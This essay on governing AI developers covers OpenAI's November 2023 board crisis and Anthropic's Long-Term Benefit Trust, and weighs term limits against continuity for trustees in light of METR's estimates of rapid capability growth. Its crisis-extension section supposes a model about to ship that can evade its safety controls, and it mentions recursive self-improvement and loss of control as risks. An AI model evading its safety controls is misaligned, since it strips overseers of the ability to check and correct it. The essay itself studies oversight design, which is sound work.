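Three of OpenAI's nine directors left during 2023: Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis in March, and Will Hurd in July. The board had not replaced any of them by November, reportedly because the remaining six directors could not agree on new members.

On 17 November four of the six remaining directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him from the board. After most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned as chief executive within days, and the directors agreed to a new board.

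| Director on 17 November 2023 | Role | On the board since | What happened to the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | 2017 or earlier | Removed, then reappointed in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President | 2019 or earlier | Left |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | 2019 or earlier | Left |
| Adam D'Angelo | Outside director | 2018 | Stayed |
| Tasha McCauley | Outside director | 2018 | Left |
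| Helen Toner | Outside director | 2021 | Left |

The vacancies may have decided the vote. Four directors were a majority of the six on the board, but if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had stayed, or the board had replaced them, there would have been nine directors and the four would have needed one more vote. Leaving seats open changes how many votes a board's largest decisions require, even if nobody intends it.

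Length of service doesn't neatly explain who voted for the dismissal. All three outside directors, who had served about four years on average, supported it. So did Sutskever, who had worked with Altman since OpenAI's foundation. The evidence on co-option fits the vote a little better. D'Angelo and McCauley both joined in 2018, a year before Altman became chief executive, so neither was co-opted in the sense that Coles and colleagues use. But Altman was a co-founder and already on the board when they arrived, so they may have owed him something even though they joined before he took the job. Toner, who joined in 2021, after Altman became chief executive, also voted for the dismissal.

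The new board began with three people: D'Angelo, the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor as chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Only D'Angelo had served on the old board. To establish what had happened, the board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed former directors and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Colleagues who had been there could have explained the events at less expense, but an outside firm had the advantage of not having taken part in the dispute.

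The board then grew again over the next 14 months.

| Date | Who joined the board |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor, Larry Summers |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo; Sam Altman returned |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi |

By the October 2025 restructuring, Simo had left the board for her executive job. Apart from Altman, eight directors remained, and they had served a little over two years on average. Without D'Angelo, the average was about 18 months, close to the average for Anthropic's trustees today. Summers resigned in November, after two years.

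Altman had also become one of the board members with the longest experience of OpenAI. Before the crisis, one of the three outside directors had joined after he became chief executive. In October 2025, seven of the eight had. If management and the board had disagreed then about what OpenAI promised in, say, 2019, only D'Angelo could have answered from his own experience as an outside director. The figures don't show that Altman chose these directors, and he was not on the board when it made the March 2024 appointments.

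OpenAI's appointments in 2026 included Paul Christiano, who had served for seven months as one of the first trustees of Anthropic's LTBT.

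## Does a fast-moving AI developer need rotation or continuity among its guardians?

A fast-moving AI developer probably needs slower rotation among its guardians than the pace of AI seems to justify. A guardian's technical knowledge will go out of date within a year or two, which is shorter than any practical term limit, so training and expert staff can do more than short terms to keep it current. A better argument for rotation is that founders stay a long time and may win over the people who oversee them. But guardians also have to remember what the company promised, and a crisis could arrive before new guardians are ready.

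### The case for rotation

The problems facing Anthropic's trustees have multiplied since 2023, and five people with permanent seats could hardly have covered them all. The trust has recruited accordingly. When Richard Fontaine joined in 2025, Anthropic pointed to AI's growing effect on national security. When Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed the effect on workers and economies. Kahn reports that Christopher Stubbs, the physicist who followed in October, had recently written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted research when models give different answers to the same question.

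But turnover can also remove expertise, and new members will supply it only if the people choosing them look for it. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields its trustees should know. Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), left the trust after seven months, and no other alignment researcher has joined since. Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, wrote in an online discussion that the trustees seemed strong on foreign policy and economic disruption but weaker on alignment and loss of control. He noted, however, that Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger.

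The founders provide a stronger argument for rotation. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through their special class of share. A guardian who also stayed indefinitely would work with the same few people for years. Morley and colleagues write that, in designing the trust, they wanted trustees to have a close working relationship with the company as well as a degree of independence. Trustees also advise management on major decisions, so over time they may end up judging the results of their own advice. This argument is an inference from research on company boards, which leaves open whether directors become more loyal to a chief executive over time.

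Money could have a similar effect. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, as saying that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Rotation would shorten each director's exposure to that temptation, but separating the two boards would address it more directly. OpenAI has done this for Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board.

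Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five trustees to make such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." A fixed end date limits the damage from a bad choice, but it also means trustees must be chosen more often, and each new choice is a risk.

### The case for continuity

Some commitments that guardians must enforce compare the present with the past. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress by AI itself. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when two conditions hold. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed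 much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's own contribution rather than, say, extra computing power.

Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. To take a position on this, a guardian needs to know how fast progress was in earlier years and what management said about it then. Someone who had followed the company during those years could challenge management's choice of baseline. A newcomer would have to rely on old papers or on the managers whose compliance is in question.

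Newcomers to term-limited legislatures relied on people with more experience, and new guardians may do the same. According to loops, the trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The notice is useful only to trustees who can tell whether the action is routine or contradicts something the company said two years earlier, and those who can't will probably ask the company.

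A crisis might also come soon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Only two of Anthropic's four current trustees served during any part of that earlier period.

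Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better ones, may be less than a year away, though he lists several ways the estimate could be wrong. On that timetable, a guardian who joined today and needed a year to learn the job would be ready at about the time the largest decisions had been made.

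OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is a reason not to expect too much from directors' experience. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how the company went through two interim chief executives in five days. In a letter, nearly 670 of its 700 employees threatened to leave and told the directors that they lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. The outside directors had about four years' experience on average, but this did not prevent the crisis, and two of the three lost their seats. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who criticised the Ben & Jerry's arrangement, told Gioino that the directors who dismissed Altman achieved the opposite of what they saw as their mission, because Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left.

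Quick rotation would not have helped either. No board can find and train a replacement in five days, so the directors serving when a crisis begins have to handle it. Whatever the length of its terms, a board therefore has reason to avoid having several newcomers at once.

### Ten doublings in one term

METR expresses progress as a time horizon, the length of software task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, a three-year term would span ten doublings:

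> Growth over a term = 2^(months in the term ÷ 3.6) = 2^(36 ÷ 3.6) = 2^10 = 1,024 times

If models could do one-hour tasks when a guardian joined, they could do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, by the end of the guardian's term.

The estimate has changed. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days for models released since 2023 and about 196 days over the whole period it had measured.

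| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in one year | Doublings in three years | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, whole period | 196 days | 1.9 | 5.6 | About 48 times |
| January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 8.4 | About 330 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 | 1,024 times |

The growth figure depends heavily on which rate continues, but even the slowest would transform what models can do during one term. The doubling time also seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. On the latest estimate, that would mean nine to eleven doublings in three years. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

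However, the ten doublings are not equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models also remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

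A guardian's knowledge of what AI can do will go out of date fastest in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Other knowledge lasts longer. A guardian who learned in 2024 which managers answer honestly can probably still use that knowledge in 2027.

The finding that long tenure does more harm at growing companies may justify somewhat faster rotation, but not rotation fast enough to keep pace with AI. If technical knowledge expired with every doubling in task length, keeping average tenure at 3.6 months would limit each guardian to about seven months, and a five-seat body would replace eight members a year. Nobody would stay long enough to learn the job. Even a one-year term spans more than three doublings, or a tenfold increase.

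New members don't necessarily bring fresh knowledge, either. Their knowledge starts to go out of date when they join, unless they keep working in the field. The ban on financial interests also excludes many people who work on frontier AI, so the trust cannot simply recruit the best-informed candidates every year.

Continuing education and expert staff are a better way to keep up with AI. Anthropic's trustees seem able to ask for both, because their right to request information also covers resources. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can refuse on grounds such as customer confidentiality or clearly unreasonable expense. A company with billions of dollars in revenue would find it hard to refuse a monthly technical briefing and two full-time analysts as too expensive.

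METR's work at Anthropic is a model for this kind of help but also shows its limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from trustees who read it in confidence, and they should ask for the full version. Even with its deep access, METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Experts can explain a dispute to guardians, who still have to decide whom to believe and what to do.

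Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a board-level committee on AI safety, to build expertise into the board. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI already has one, which sits within the nonprofit and can halt the release of a model. Such a committee makes it less important for every guardian to be a specialist, but it also makes a specialist's departure more disruptive, so those seats in particular should have successors ready.

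### Four rules for a five-seat body

Under yearly renewal without a limit, turnover depends on how often members continue. Suppose each member has an 80 percent chance of reappointment at the end of every year, with the other 20 percent covering both members who decline to stay and members whose colleagues drop them. Everyone serves the first year, 80 percent serve a second, 64 percent serve a third, and so on. The expected length of service is the sum of these chances:

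> Expected service = 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 years

Each of the five seats has a 20 percent chance of changing hands in any year, so one member leaves each year on average (5 × 0.2).

The table compares this with three other rules. It assumes that members under the two six-year rules serve the full six years, that vacancies are filled immediately, and that members with indefinite seats stay for 15 years, which is only a guess.

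| Rule | Expected service | Exits per year | Average tenure | Who can end a member's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly renewal, no limit | 5 years | 1 | 4.5 years | Colleagues, every year |
| Two three-year terms | 6 years | 0.83 | 3 years | Colleagues, once, after three years |
| One six-year term | 6 years | 0.83 | 3 years | Colleagues, only for a stated cause |
| Indefinite service | 15 years | 0.33 | 7.5 years | The member, or colleagues if the rules let them remove someone |

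Yearly renewal produces the most departures, yet the members serving under it on any given date have a longer average tenure than those under either six-year rule. About 26 percent would serve more than six years and 11 percent more than ten, and they hold their seats for so long that they raise the average.

Departures under yearly renewal are also irregular. On these assumptions, nobody would leave in about a third of years, and two or more members would leave in about a quarter. With staggered six-year terms, one member would leave each year for five years, and nobody would leave in the sixth.

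This comparison depends mostly on the 80 percent chance of renewal each year. At 90 percent, expected service doubles to ten years and exits fall to one every two years. If colleagues always renew one another and nobody resigns, members serve indefinitely. Anthropic's trust has so far lost one member for about every 27 months of combined service, which corresponds to a renewal chance of roughly 56 percent. Under yearly renewal, turnover therefore depends almost entirely on the members' habits and other careers.

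The first three rules bring in new expertise at about the same rate, with a seat opening every 12 months under yearly renewal and about every 14 months under the six-year rules. They differ in how easily a majority can remove a critic. Gioino quotes Fried's advice to look beyond the present members of a governance body and "imagine successors who are not as congenial." Today's trustees might use the annual vote only to remove people who neglect the work. A later majority that was close to management could use it to drop a critic within months, and would also have to consult the chief executive about the replacement.

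One six-year term removes that threat but makes Frazier's gamble riskier, because a poorly chosen member stays for six years unless their conduct justifies removal. Two three-year terms let the body correct a mistake halfway through, but they give every member a reason to be agreeable in the third year. Indefinite service suits an AI developer least, because with one departure every three years, it would take 15 years to replace all five guardians, who would spend that time alongside the same founders.

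Of the four, a single six-year term looks best where founders are likely to stay and the main danger is leniency towards them. Two three-year terms make more sense if the trustees doubt their own ability to choose well. This ranking draws on the experience of judges, regulators and company directors, because no AI developer has tried either rule for long enough to learn from. A guaranteed term would still leave trustees exposed to investors. Fried told Gioino that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust, a power Fried approves of because he expects it to restrain the trustees.

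### Empty seats

Rotation does more harm when replacements are slow. The average number of empty seats is roughly the number of exits per year multiplied by the years it takes to fill each seat. With one exit a year and a 12-month search, a five-seat body would have about one empty seat at any time. If it filled each seat in six months, it would have an empty seat about half the time.

A six-month deadline for filling vacancies would therefore help. Among outside observers, loops urged the trust to fill the seat on Anthropic's board that Jay Kreps left in May, and Kingston had seen no timeline for doing so. The deadline could cover both the trust's own seats and those of the directors it elects.

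The objection to a deadline is that haste leads to poor choices, particularly when conflicts of interest exclude so many candidates. A deadline also needs a consequence for missing it. If the appointment then passes to management, management gains from delay, while an outside body, such as a university or a scientific academy, would need to understand the job. A milder version would require the trustees to explain a late appointment in public and give a date by which they expect to make it.

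Fixed terms make deadlines easier to meet, because the body knows years ahead when a seat will open and can start the search early. Under yearly renewal, a departure may be uncertain until the vote. No rule on terms would have given much notice of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's exit in August 2026, so a body also needs a short list of people it could approach at any time.

### Jobs at the company

Anthropic announced Cuéllar's executive job on 4 August 2026, according to Dastin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (2026). A one-year bar on joining the company after leaving the trust would have delayed the move until August 2027. Under such a bar, a job offer would also tempt a sitting trustee less, since it could be gone by the time the year ended. The simplest version would be a promise by the company not to hire trustees within a year of their leaving, because the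 company makes the offers and the remaining trustees can hold it to its promise.

The bar would deter people who work in AI more than other candidates, especially if it covered rival developers. Christiano left Anthropic's trust in April 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. A one-year or two-year bar covering rivals would have allowed this, but a three-year bar would have kept an alignment researcher off a board that needed one. A one-year or two-year bar limited to the company the guardian oversaw seems a reasonable compromise.

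A waiting period cannot prevent an informal promise of a later job. Trustees should also have to tell their colleagues as soon as they begin talking to the company about a job, and stay out of decisions while the talks continue. Longer terms help a little too, because a trustee with four years left has less need to think about the next job than one whose term is about to end.

### Terms that end during a crisis

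Suppose a guardian's six-year term ends in March, and in February the company discovers that a model about to go on sale can evade its safety controls. The guardian knows the history of those controls, and a successor would need weeks to understand the problem. A rule allowing one extension of up to six months would let the guardian stay until the decision is made.

Guardians who want to stay could use a crisis to justify an exception to term limits, and at an AI developer they could easily find one. Anthropic has already told investors that it may soon cross its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, so a loosely worded exception could apply to every term that ends in the next few years. If the exception depends on management's own announcements, management could keep a friendly guardian by declaring an emergency, or let a critic's term expire by denying that there was one.

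Tight conditions on term extensions would reduce the risk. A five-seat body could require three of the other four members to agree to an extension, publish the reason for it, and ban a second one for the same person. It could also choose not to allow extensions. If terms are staggered, four of the five guardians will remain when the fifth leaves, and the departing member can advise them for six months without a vote.
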